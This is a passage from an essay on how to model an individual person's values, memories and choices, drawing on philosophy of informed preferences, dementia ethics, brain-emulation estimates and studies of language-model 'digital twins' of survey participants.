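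Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, asked Ku how her method compared with Christiano's. He liked that Christiano's takes fewer stands on the nature of morality. He also worried that people's moral views depend heavily on competition for status, and that some people are in competitions that make them want to protect their views from further reflection.

Ku answered that status is one of several distorting influences, and that her method avoids them by following only correct reasoning from a person's norms. She thought these influences were a bigger problem for Christiano, because simulating an entire person means simulating all their biases. The simulated people might stop learning, go subtly insane in such strange circumstances, or gradually come to hold different values from the originals. She was also unwilling to trust any individual's morality with so much, since even people we admire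 turn out to have had serious moral blind spots.

Ku's answer works if the method can distinguish a norm from a distortion. Suppose Ana thinks that loyal people do not reconsider their loyalties. That could be one of her deepest standards, or something she picked up from friends who would have ended the friendship if she had said otherwise. Dai worries about cases like this, which seem hard to settle without first deciding what kind of influence counts as a distortion.

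Behaviour alone can't settle them. Let $R$ be what a person wants, $p$ the way she turns wants into actions, and $\pi$ her resulting behaviour. *normative assumptions need not be complex* calls $p$ and $R$ compatible with her behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Ana always chooses the more formal word. She may want formality and be good at choosing it, or she may want plain language and consistently choose the wrong word. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not help. Mindermann and Armstrong point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either. An absurd account, in which she wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake, may well be simpler than the true one.

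Choosing between the pairs requires what *normative assumptions need not be complex* calls a normative assumption, such as that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Ku adds one by preferring interpretations that make the person reasonable. She also looks inside the brain, which might contain separate machinery for wanting and for planning, though this is not guaranteed. Her method therefore depends on the builder's ethical choices as much as Christiano's does. One advantage is that these choices are written down, so other people can criticise them, and they do not depend on how long a recording lasted.

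One reader asked Ku whether a brain contains enough to settle what its owner wants. A thermostat's spring, for example, opens or closes a switch as the room warms up. Whether the thermostat "wants" the room warm or cold depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, which can't be determined from the spring alone. Ku replied that people refer to things outside themselves by reasoning about what causes their experiences, and that this reasoning happens in the brain. If she is right, Ana's norms need to be extracted along with some of her beliefs, such as which man is her husband.

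### Changing what the person knows

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed altering the person on purpose. Suppose you want a diamond that is in one of two boxes. You guess that it is in box A, but it is in box B. You would choose box A, but there is a clear sense in which you want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this your volition. Finding it requires imagining that you know something you don't.

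Yudkowsky goes much further. In his proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where their wishes agreed. He intended this for humanity as a whole, but the same idea can apply to Ana alone. He saw that the result might be hard for a person to recognise, and used the word "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain an extrapolated decision to the person as she is now. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also recommended building on theories of ideal preferences, partly because human values are too complex for anyone to specify directly.

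Philosophers had been discussing such theories for some time. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and circumstances would want the ordinary Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton thinks this is what makes the fluids good for him.

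The informed Lonnie is plausibly still Lonnie, but David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that larger choices are different. To advise Ana on whether to give up translating and join a convent, the adviser must know what each life would be like for her. Reading about them may not be enough. If the adviser tries out one life and then the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. A person raised in a closed religious community may live as she does partly because she has never known anything else, and nobody who remembers a career in publishing can experience that.

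Sobel considers letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next, and then remember them all at once. But it is hard to predict what this would do to someone, or to see why we should trust her verdict afterwards. She might see Ana's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ana would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can learn from an experience depends on what they are like. A stubborn person and a pliable one would learn different things from a year in a convent. To appreciate every life open to her, Ana would need sensitivities she lacks, and acquiring them would change her character. The adviser might then be someone else, and Ana could reasonably ask why a stranger's preferences should determine what is good for her.

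Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness would not cover part of this problem, because it depends only on how many links remain, regardless of how much has been added. Suppose the adviser keeps everything in Ana's mind and gains memories of 999 other lives. Every link to Ana remains, but her past is a thousandth of what the adviser remembers. This is a little like Parfit's story of two people fusing into one, except that Ana would be fusing with 999 others.

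One reply to Sobel and Rosati is that the adviser need not be Ana. We take advice from doctors and friends, and Railton asks what the adviser would want *for* the ordinary person, not for herself. This helps when the adviser finds ordinary life unbearable, since she can understand that Ana does not. It helps less with Rosati's question, because Ana follows her doctor's advice for her own reasons to trust him, and she would need similar reasons to trust a woman who had lived 1,000 lives.

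Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) suggested replacing the single adviser with a parliament of many versions of the person, each of whom has experienced only some of the possible lives. No member would have to hold everything in mind at once, but somebody would have to choose the members and the voting rules. Another suggestion is to change Ana in small steps, each of which she approves beforehand. That would show her some respect, but a chain of approved steps can still end with someone the original Ana would have hated to become.

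For most practical purposes, giving the adviser less than full information is probably better. Suppose Ana mistakenly thinks that the publisher's client is the buyer in a contract. Telling her model that the client is the seller may change her translation while hardly changing who she is. A theory of what would be best for someone's whole life requires full information, but a publisher with one difficult clause needs only the facts that bear on it and a model of Ana when she is rested.

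### Predicting what a patient would choose

Suppose Ana has a severe stroke, and her doctors ask her husband whether she would want a ventilator. Under American medical ethics, he should generally give the answer Ana would have given, a standard called substituted judgement. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients and their chosen decision-makers separately answered the same hypothetical questions. The decision-makers predicted the patients' answers correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

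Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use surveys of people who resembled a patient in characteristics such as age and sex to estimate what that patient would choose. It would treat Ana as a type of person and need none of her memories.

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version that would further train a language model on a patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. They compare the result to a digital psychological twin. The model might learn Ana's reasons as well as her likely choice, for instance from a letter about how her father died.

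The personalised predictor would also have to do better than a guess based only on the type of patient. Suppose 75 per cent of women in Ana's condition would refuse the ventilator. A program that answered "refuse" for all of them would be right 75 per cent of the time without using anything Ana wrote. If the personalised predictor reached 77 per cent, reading what each patient wrote would have added only 2 points, though those might still matter to the patients concerned.

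Nathaniel Sharadin had compared the original predictor to a problem in law. If the only evidence against a bus company is that it owns 80 per cent of the buses in town, many people think a court should not hold it responsible for an accident, even though it probably was. They want evidence about this particular accident. Likewise, what most people like Ana would choose may seem the wrong sort of reason to withdraw her treatment. Earp's version still relies on statistics about other people, even though it uses Ana's own words, because a language model interprets those words using patterns learned from millions of others. Sharadin replied that the personalised predictor was neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

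There may also be no preference to predict. Ana may never have thought about ventilators. If she could talk, she would form a view by asking questions, looking at her husband's face and perhaps changing her mind overnight. Ten thousand emails about commas and deadlines are little help in predicting what she would decide. The model will produce an answer anyway, and that answer would be less misleading if it came with a warning about how little evidence her records provide.

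Some patients care less about which treatment they get than about who decides. If Ana would have wanted her husband to choose, even if he might choose wrongly, then using a model to overrule him goes against her wishes, however well it predicts her opinion of ventilators. Earp and colleagues could accept this and use the model only to advise him.

The publisher's problem of what to correct also arises in medicine. Suppose several of Ana's letters express a horror of ventilators because she believes nobody ever comes off one. A faithful predictor would keep that belief and refuse a ventilator on her behalf. A doctor talking to Ana would have told her that many patients do come off, and she might then have agreed to a week's trial. The model should have the corrected fact, as Lonnie's adviser does. There is no similar case for correcting her dislike of dependence, because it is not a factual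 error and is part of what the doctors are asking about.

### The earlier person or the present one

If a stroke leaves Ana unable to say what she wants, only her earlier views can be consulted. If she has dementia, she may still have wishes, and they may conflict with what she said before.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described a few years earlier. Margo read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random. She painted the same picture again and again and enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that, when she was well, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asks whether doctors should let her die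 if she now catches pneumonia.

Dworkin thinks they should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form views about her critical ones. Her earlier views about her life therefore still stand, and they cover the part of it she lives with dementia. On this account, a representation used to make decisions for Ana should come from a snapshot taken before her illness.

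Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and don't care much about its overall shape. They may also sign such documents with a poor idea of what dementia is like. Margo's life turned out to be much happier than she might have feared, but she had lost the ability to revise her decision. Dresser would give more weight to Margo as she is now. In earlier work, Dresser had also used Parfit's ideas to ask whether someone with so few psychological links to the signer is bound by the document at all. That argument applies best to very advanced dementia, since patients at earlier stages keep much of their character and knowledge.

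Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but thinks he was wrong about what many patients have lost. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that people can value things without being able to survey their whole lives. A value differs from a desire because the person thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring. A smoker may be delighted to lose the craving for cigarettes, but a mother does not want to stop caring about her children. Jaworska describes a man with Alzheimer's, known as Dr. B, who took pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He still had his own values, although he needed other people to work out how to act on them.

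If Jaworska is right, a builder can't settle the matter by choosing one snapshot of a person. Suppose Ana wrote at 60 that she would rather die than live without her work as a translator. At 80 she has dementia and can no longer translate, but she is visibly happy when her grandson visits. If she only enjoys the visits, Dworkin could still say her earlier wish should prevail. If she also thinks she ought to be there for the boy, she has a value that isn't in the letters she wrote in her sixties, and someone has to learn it from her as she is now.

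A personalised predictor could easily miss it. Ana has left 40 years of fluent letters and emails, and at 80 she speaks a few broken sentences a day. A model trained on all of this in proportion to its length would mostly represent the earlier Ana, so its answers would tend to match Dworkin's position even if its builders had not chosen that position. To prevent this, they would have to date every record and decide how much weight to give the recent ones.

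## Capturing the content: brain scans and personal records

Ana's letters and emails give an uneven picture of her, because she wrote constantly about some things and never about others. A sufficiently detailed scan of her brain would avoid this problem by copying its physical structure and, with it, her memory of the wedding, her Portuguese, her patience and her friend's secret, without anyone having to think to include them.

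The drawback of a brain scan is that nobody could choose what to leave out. Neuroscientists can't tell which of Ana's connections hold the secret, and those connections probably help to store other things too, so a builder could not simply delete it. Someone working from records constantly has to choose what to include. Ana can keep the secret out of her diary, but she will also leave out events she doesn't think to mention.

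### How much a scan would have to store

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates the storage that an emulation of a human brain would need at different levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the model stores | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 100,000 regions and 10 million connections between them | 0.00003 |
| Groups of neurons | 100 million groups and 10 trillion connections | 50 |
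| Spiking neural network | 100 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion connections | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and similar states in small sections of each neuron | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each section | 1 million |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10 million |
| Protein states | Also the states of groups of proteins | 100 million |
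| Protein locations | Also where those groups are within the cell | 1 billion |
| Single molecules | The type, position and velocity of every molecule | 310 trillion |

The first row would fit on any phone, but it describes wiring that all human brains share, so it would contain nothing specific to Ana. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking neural network and the metabolome. One of them, John Fiala, thought a spiking network was the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one brain. Others thought this would require at least the electrophysiology.

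A spiking network model records which neurons connect to which, and the state of each connection. The figure of 8,000 terabytes comes from multiplying 1,000 trillion connections by eight bytes, four for where the connection leads and four for its state. The figure is rough because four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion destinations, and the model has 100 billion neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their estimates as debatable and accurate only to an order of magnitude.

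The images from which a builder would extract such a model take up far more space. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* summarises, put the images of a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, at about 500 petabytes. Scaled up by neuron count, a human brain would need about 700 million terabytes, close to the roadmap's estimate of a billion for a complete electron-microscope map. The spiking network is roughly 100,000 times smaller, so the builder still has to decide which physical features to extract from the images, though never has to choose between remembering the wedding and knowing Portuguese.

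### Whether lasting structure holds the memories

A scan of Ana's brain structure would probably miss the phone number, and it can capture her older memories only if they are stored in lasting structure. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists about this between August and October 2024. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and people whose work had appeared at a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 33 from the engram researchers and 279 from the conference group.

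Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths, rather than in molecular details. Fewer of the survey's respondents, 45.6 per cent, agreed that it would be possible in theory to extract at least one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an animal's whole brain, including its individual molecules. Another 32.1 per cent disagreed.

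Someone could consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second, because the connections might hold the route in a form that only someone who knows how that brain uses them could interpret. When the survey asked what else a reader might need, the most common answers were recordings of changing brain activity (46.5 per cent) and information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43 per cent).

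The survey also asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, an existing technique that fixes a brain's structure chemically and then stores the brain at a very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that a brain preserved this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. But the answers clustered around 75 and 10 per cent, so the median falls between two groups rather than reflecting a common opinion. The engram researchers were less hopeful than the conference group, with a median of 30 per cent against 50, but the difference could have been due to chance.

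Respondents gave a median probability of 40 per cent that a preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories if scientists had recorded brain activity only in other members of the species. The median rose to 62 per cent if scientists also had detailed recordings from that animal's cells. If the respondents are right, Ana should have her brain recorded while she is alive as well as preserved afterwards, although nobody can yet record all the cells in a human brain.

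This is a survey of opinion, and only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. The team's affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death, though the invitations did not reveal the specific questions. A more serious limitation for Ana is that the survey treated long-term memory as one thing, so she can't learn from it whether her memory of the wedding is at greater risk than her fluency in Portuguese.

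The questions also assumed that preservation had worked perfectly. Outside the laboratory, a brain usually goes without blood for some time before anyone can preserve it, and it may lose cells and synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest a further survey about brains preserved under these conditions.

### Where brain emulation stands in 2026

The most complete brain maps of animals with complex behaviour come from fruit flies. To make one, researchers harden the brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes two such maps. One, from 2024, covers the brain of a female fly, with 139,255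 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The other, published in September 2026, covers the nervous system of a male, with 166,700 neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a working model by adding a simple rule that each neuron accumulates input until it reaches a threshold, fires and starts again. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, but not how strong the synapses were. Software had predicted which chemical each synapse used, and the team gave all the neurons the same threshold because nobody can measure it in every cell. Even so, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments were correct.

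That is impressive for such a simple model, but the predictions were about how flies start feeding and clean their antennae, which they do by instinct. The predictions don't show that the model kept anything this particular fly had learned. For Ana's purposes, a better test would be to scan a fly that had learned to avoid a certain smell and see whether the model avoided it too.

Another experiment, the "digital sphinx", shows how misleading a lifelike result can be. Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington used the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons to control a simulated fly's body. They connected the two with a small network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The simulated fly walked convincingly, although a worm's brain contains no information about how to use six legs. Similarly, if a builder used a language model trained on Ana's emails to turn her emulation's activity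 into speech, the emulation might sound like her however little the scan had captured.

Mapping a whole mouse brain is still a plan. The Wellcome Trust's report estimated that it could take 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost between 7 and 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press now puts the whole project at about five years and 100 million dollars. The new estimate is lower mainly because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, label neurons in different colours and leave much of the proofreading to software.

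SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders took the biological details from databases of cell types and connections rather than from a scan of one animal. Researchers may learn a lot from it about how seizures spread through a mouse's cortex, but it is not based on a particular mouse whose memories it could have.

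Work on human brains is much less detailed. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility. The planned "digital twin" would model the human brain in general, though 140 hours per person might also reveal a good deal about how individuals differ. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields and can't show individual synapses.

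Fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. According to the article in Asimov Press, it is plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were less optimistic, with median estimates of a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by about 2075 and an even chance by about 2125. Either forecast is too late for Ana, who is dying now. She could have her brain preserved in the hope that it can be emulated later, but she could also start writing things down.

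### How many bits turn an average brain into Ana's

Whether writing things down could achieve much depends on how much there is to record. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern Branwen asks how much information it would take to turn a model of an average brain into a model of a particular person. If a publisher already has a standard contract, a lawyer can send a page of changes instead of the whole document. Similarly, if $L$ is the length of the shortest description of something,

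$$L(\text{Ana}) \approx L(\text{average brain}) + L(\text{Ana, given an average brain})$$

The first term on the right could be enormous, but builders would have to supply it only once. Branwen argues that the second term is fairly small.

His best evidence comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated in 1986 how much people remember over a lifetime. Landauer measured how much information people retained after reading text or looking at pictures, and concluded that they take in about 2 bits per second. He also estimated that they lose about a billionth of what they hold every second. If $a$ is the rate of intake, $\lambda$ the rate of loss and $t$ the time spent awake, a simple model of this gives

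$$M(t) = \frac{a}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

Seventy years contain about 1.5 billion waking seconds, so the formula gives roughly 1.55 billion bits. Landauer himself estimated a net gain of 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes. The roadmap's spiking network would need about 46 million times as much storage.

This difference matters to anyone working from records. Branwen calculates that someone who typed quickly during every waking moment of their life would produce about 22 gigabytes of text, less than 1/300,000 of 8,000 terabytes. If the larger figure measured what makes Ana herself, a diary could hold only a tiny fraction of it. If Landauer's figure is nearer the truth, her emails and other writings could easily contain more bits than her memory does, though many of those bits would concern things she has forgotten.

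Branwen also cites an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but a life lasts only about a billion seconds, so there are 100,000 synapses to adjust for every second of experience. Only constant sights, sounds and bodily sensations could provide enough information for that. People perceive much the same world, so much of what their brains learn is presumably similar.

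Many patients recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of their brain. This suggests that the brain has a lot of spare capacity, but it is weaker evidence that memories take up little space, because a patient can relearn how to walk and talk without getting back whatever the missing half had stored.

The main weakness of Branwen's argument, at least for Ana's husband, is that a model could predict most of what Ana does and still lack specific things she knows. Branwen replies that anything important in a person's past should be detectable from its effects. For example, if childhood abuse left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the records will show the absence of relationships, and a model needs to reproduce the inability, not the memory of the forgotten abuse. This is plausible for influences on character, but Ana's knowledge that the will is in the biscuit tin behind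 the boiler affects almost nothing she does until somebody asks her where it is.

A small amount of missing information can also be practically impossible to guess. If $b$ bits are missing and every possibility is equally likely, the chance of guessing correctly is $2^{-b}$. Suppose Ana might have put the will in any of 1,000 places in the house. Recording the right one takes only 10 bits, but a model without them will guess correctly only about once in 1,000 attempts. Thirty unrelated facts of this size would fit into a 50-character text message, but a model would have practically no chance of guessing them all. Branwen concedes that an intelligence score and five trait scores are nowhere near enough for someone to continue as the same person. He claims only that they are much better value for money than recording the state of some neurons.

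### Which facts to record first

Ana has limited time, so the order in which she records things matters. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to model a living person by giving a language model a very long list of facts about them and correcting it with the person's help. Turchin's rule is to begin with facts that are predictive, valuable and unique. His examples of highly predictive facts include a person's age, nationality and mother tongue. The name of his literature teacher is much less predictive, since he thinks of her only when someone asks, and phone numbers he has forgotten predict nothing.

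The three criteria often conflict. Ana's native language helps predict almost everything she writes, but millions of people share it. The biscuit tin is valuable and unique but predicts almost nothing. The earlier formula for the expected gain from including an item, $p(1-g)v$, is one way to combine the criteria, since predictive facts usually have a high $p$, unique ones a low $g$ and valuable ones a high $v$.

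The formula also shows that the best order depends on what the builder already has. If Ana hands over 40 years of emails, her mother tongue will be obvious from them, so writing it down adds nothing. She should spend her time on what the emails leave out. Similarly, Turchin and Sitelew point out that recording someone's life around the clock with cameras and microphones would miss many of the most important events, because they happened long ago, in private or only in the person's mind.

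Suppose Ana can manage 40 hours of interviews and records 20 facts an hour. Turchin recommends a main list of at least 100 facts and preferably 500. A list of 500 would take 25 hours, leaving time for another 300 facts, which could cover promises, secrets and things only her husband would ask about. Turchin would include short descriptions of close friends and relatives in the main file, which would help the model identify the person it was talking to.

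How a builder stores the facts also matters. Turchin and Sitelew put the main facts in the text that the language model reads before every answer. They put ordinary memories in a separate store, which the model searches when those memories seem relevant, and use old records of things the person has forgotten only as a source of further facts. If a random memory is included among the main facts, it comes up too often in the answers.

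This is close to Cherniak's distinction between active beliefs and beliefs in long-term memory. However, the language model's search won't follow the way Ana's own memory is organized. It might immediately find that the office closes at three on Tuesdays, whereas Ana would have forgotten to check and called anyway.

Turchin tried the method on himself, and by his own estimate the model reproduced facts about his life much better than his personality and style. A list also depends on what its subject notices and is willing to admit. Ana might describe herself as patient and not think to mention late trains, so it makes sense to ask her husband for some facts too.

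### What the number of bits measures

A decimal digit carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, so a seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits. A score on a hundred-point scale carries up to $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64 bits, so five trait scores take about 33 bits. The table compares these with other things a builder might want to record.

| Item | Bits | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
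| Whether her friend's husband is the boy's father | 1 | Who these people are, and why it is a secret |
| Which of 1,000 places the will is in | 10 | What a will is, and that Ana made one |
| The phone number | 23 | Whose number it is, and why she is ringing |
| Five trait scores | 33 | When she shows each trait, and what she values |
| A language | 12 million | The skill of speaking it fluently |
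| Landauer's estimate of lifetime memory | 1.4 billion | Many skills and habits, and the machinery for using what she remembers |
| The roadmap's spiking network | 64,000 trillion | Hormones, the body and most of the chemistry inside cells |

Branwen cites research estimating that a speaker's knowledge of a language amounts to about 1.5 megabytes. By that estimate, Ana's Portuguese is less than 1 per cent of what she remembers, yet she has earned her living from it for decades.

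The phone number and the five scores take almost the same number of bits, although Ana will forget the number within a minute and her character has lasted for most of her life. The figure for the scores is probably too high, because with the more realistic ten levels used earlier they would take about 17 bits, fewer than the phone number.

The size of an item in bits depends on how many possibilities it rules out, not on its consequences. Learning whether Ana's friend's husband is the boy's father rules out only one possibility, but it could end a marriage. Conversely, most of the spiking network's bits may describe how Ana sees edges and keeps her balance. She couldn't live without these abilities, but nobody would need to copy them from her in particular.

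Landauer's figure and the roadmap's could both be right, because Landauer estimated how much people can show they have learned, while the roadmap counts the information needed to specify every connection. He suggested that the brain uses its enormous extra capacity to make memories easy to find and resistant to damage. If so, a file containing all 1.4 billion bits would still need a working mind to use it, and an average brain might be enough for that.

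Ana could also combine the two methods. Branwen suggests that diaries might make up for a badly preserved brain. If the damage destroyed her memory of the wedding, the emulation could at least read about it. She can't predict which memories would be lost, so she should write down the important ones even if she expects the preservation to work. She could tell her husband where the will is.

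## Testing the result: language-model replicas of real people

A builder can give a language model Ana's interviews, emails and lists of facts and tell it to answer questions as she would, which makes the model a replica of her. Researchers usually call such replicas digital twins, and they have built them for thousands of living people. Those people can answer the same questions themselves, so researchers can compare their answers with the replicas' and measure how much each kind of record helps.

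### Scoring a replica against the person's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share. The language model GPT-4o was given each participant's whole interview and used to predict that person's answers.

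People do not always agree with themselves, so the participants repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. They gave the same survey answer 81.25 per cent of the time, and the replicas matched their original answers 68.85 per cent of the time. The team divided the second figure by the first:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

Replicas given only a demographic profile (age, gender, race and political ideology) scored 0.71 on this measure. Those given a short paragraph the participants had written about themselves scored about the same, 0.70. The interview therefore helped a good deal more than either.

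A replica can score above 1. Suppose Ana would agree with some statement on 80 per cent of days and disagree on the rest. If her answers on different days are independent, the chance that two of them match is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A replica that always agrees has an 80 per cent chance of matching any one of her answers, so it scores $0.8/0.68 \approx 1.18$. It predicts her answer better than her own answer from another day would, because it leaves out her variability.

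### Which records helped

Most of the interview added little to the score. When the team randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Replacing the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, lowered it only to 0.83. This doesn't show that Ana's way of speaking is unimportant, because a multiple-choice survey doesn't measure it.

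The 2024 version of the study also concluded that interviews were more informative than survey answers. A revised version from November 2026, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, found them about equally useful.

| What the replica received | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | .73 | .27 |
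| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | .75 | .27 |
| Survey and other test answers | 69.3% | .82 | .29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | .83 | .28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | .86 | .29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | .95 | .21 |

The method had changed as well as the model. In 2024 the team hid all of a person's answers in the same category as the question, but in 2026 it hid only the answers to the survey questions it was asking. The later replicas could therefore use answers to closely related questions, which may explain part of the improvement.

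To see how much a record adds, it helps to subtract what the demographic profile achieves by itself. If $A$ is the replica's accuracy, $B$ the accuracy with the profile alone and $R$ the person's own consistency, the share of the gap that the record closes is

$$\frac{A-B}{R-B}$$

This is 9.0 out of 19.1 points (47 per cent) for the interview, and 65 per cent for the interview and survey together.

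The interviews contained direct answers to only about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the replica presumably relied on what similar people usually say.

None of the records improved predictions of the games. Guessing the average choice for everybody gives an error of .28, and no replica in the table did noticeably better. The replicas' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. The games were also the only part of the test in which a participant's choice could cost them money. What Ana says about generosity in an interview might not show how much she would give away.

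The revised study also tested whether the replicas captured individuals. Replicas given only a demographic profile agreed 75 per cent of the time with a replica given no information about the person, and 61 per cent of the time with the actual person. For replicas given the interview and survey, these figures were 64 and 73 per cent. In a stricter test, replicas given the interview and survey agreed with the person only 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic stereotype.

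Three members of the team founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it, although the team designed the study before the company existed. They have kept the interviews private to protect the participants, so other researchers can't easily check whether better replicas are possible.

### When the questions are new

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a similar, publicly available collection of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances. The replicas saw most of these answers and predicted the rest with 71.72 per cent accuracy. The participants' own consistency was 81.72 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.88. But random guessing was 59.17 per cent accurate, which gives a ratio of 0.72. The replicas closed 56 per cent of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own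 consistency.

Some of the replicas' mistakes came from having more knowledge than the people they copied. One question mentioned a number meant to influence the answer, then asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Nearly 99 per cent of the replicas gave the correct figure, 54. About 45 per cent of the participants said they would refuse a vaccine that was dangerous, but less so than the disease, compared with 4 per cent of their replicas.

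Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with the same participants, on topics such as sharing news articles and the use of algorithms in hiring. Across 164 outcomes, replicas given only a demographic profile had an accuracy of 0.746, and adding the hundreds of other answers in the full record raised it only to 0.748. Replicas with no personal information reached 0.734, and random guessing 0.629.

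More information about each person helped the replicas tell people apart. The correlation between the replicas' answers and the participants' was .197 with the full record, .145 with the profile and .080 with nothing. Suppose Ana rates her feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and Marta rates hers at 4. Replicas given only demographics might answer 3 for both women, while replicas given more information might answer 3 for Ana and 5 for Marta. All four answers are wrong by one point, but only the second pair puts Marta above Ana. Still, a correlation of .197 explains only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

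The replicas' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full replicas' answers differed from the demographic replicas' by 0.132 on average and from those of the people they represented by 0.252, so the full replicas had mostly captured each person's demographic group.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues correlated the replicas' answers with the real answers across people for each question, whereas Park's team correlated them across questions for each person. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than anxious, so replicas that all had the average personality could still do well on Park's measure.

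Replicas probably also do better on questions similar to those they were built from. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built replicas of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Their best correlation between people was .590, about three times Peng's. Answers about jobs, households and income are closely related, so a replica can often infer one from the others. Newer models seem a less likely explanation, since Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and did no better than with GPT-4.1. The agency's model may therefore predict Ana's reaction to ordinary jobs quite well but her reaction to an unfamiliar one poorly.

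### Whether to add more or choose better

Kinzinger and Hartmann added survey answers to the record in stages, ranking the questions by how much people's answers varied. Accuracy kept rising as the record grew, but most of the improvement came with the first three quarters of the questions. With the complete record, the original questions and answers gave better results than a prose summary. Toubia and colleagues also found that a summary did worse, by nearly four percentage points. In Peng's studies, however, a statement-based summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. How well a summary works presumably depends on what it leaves out.

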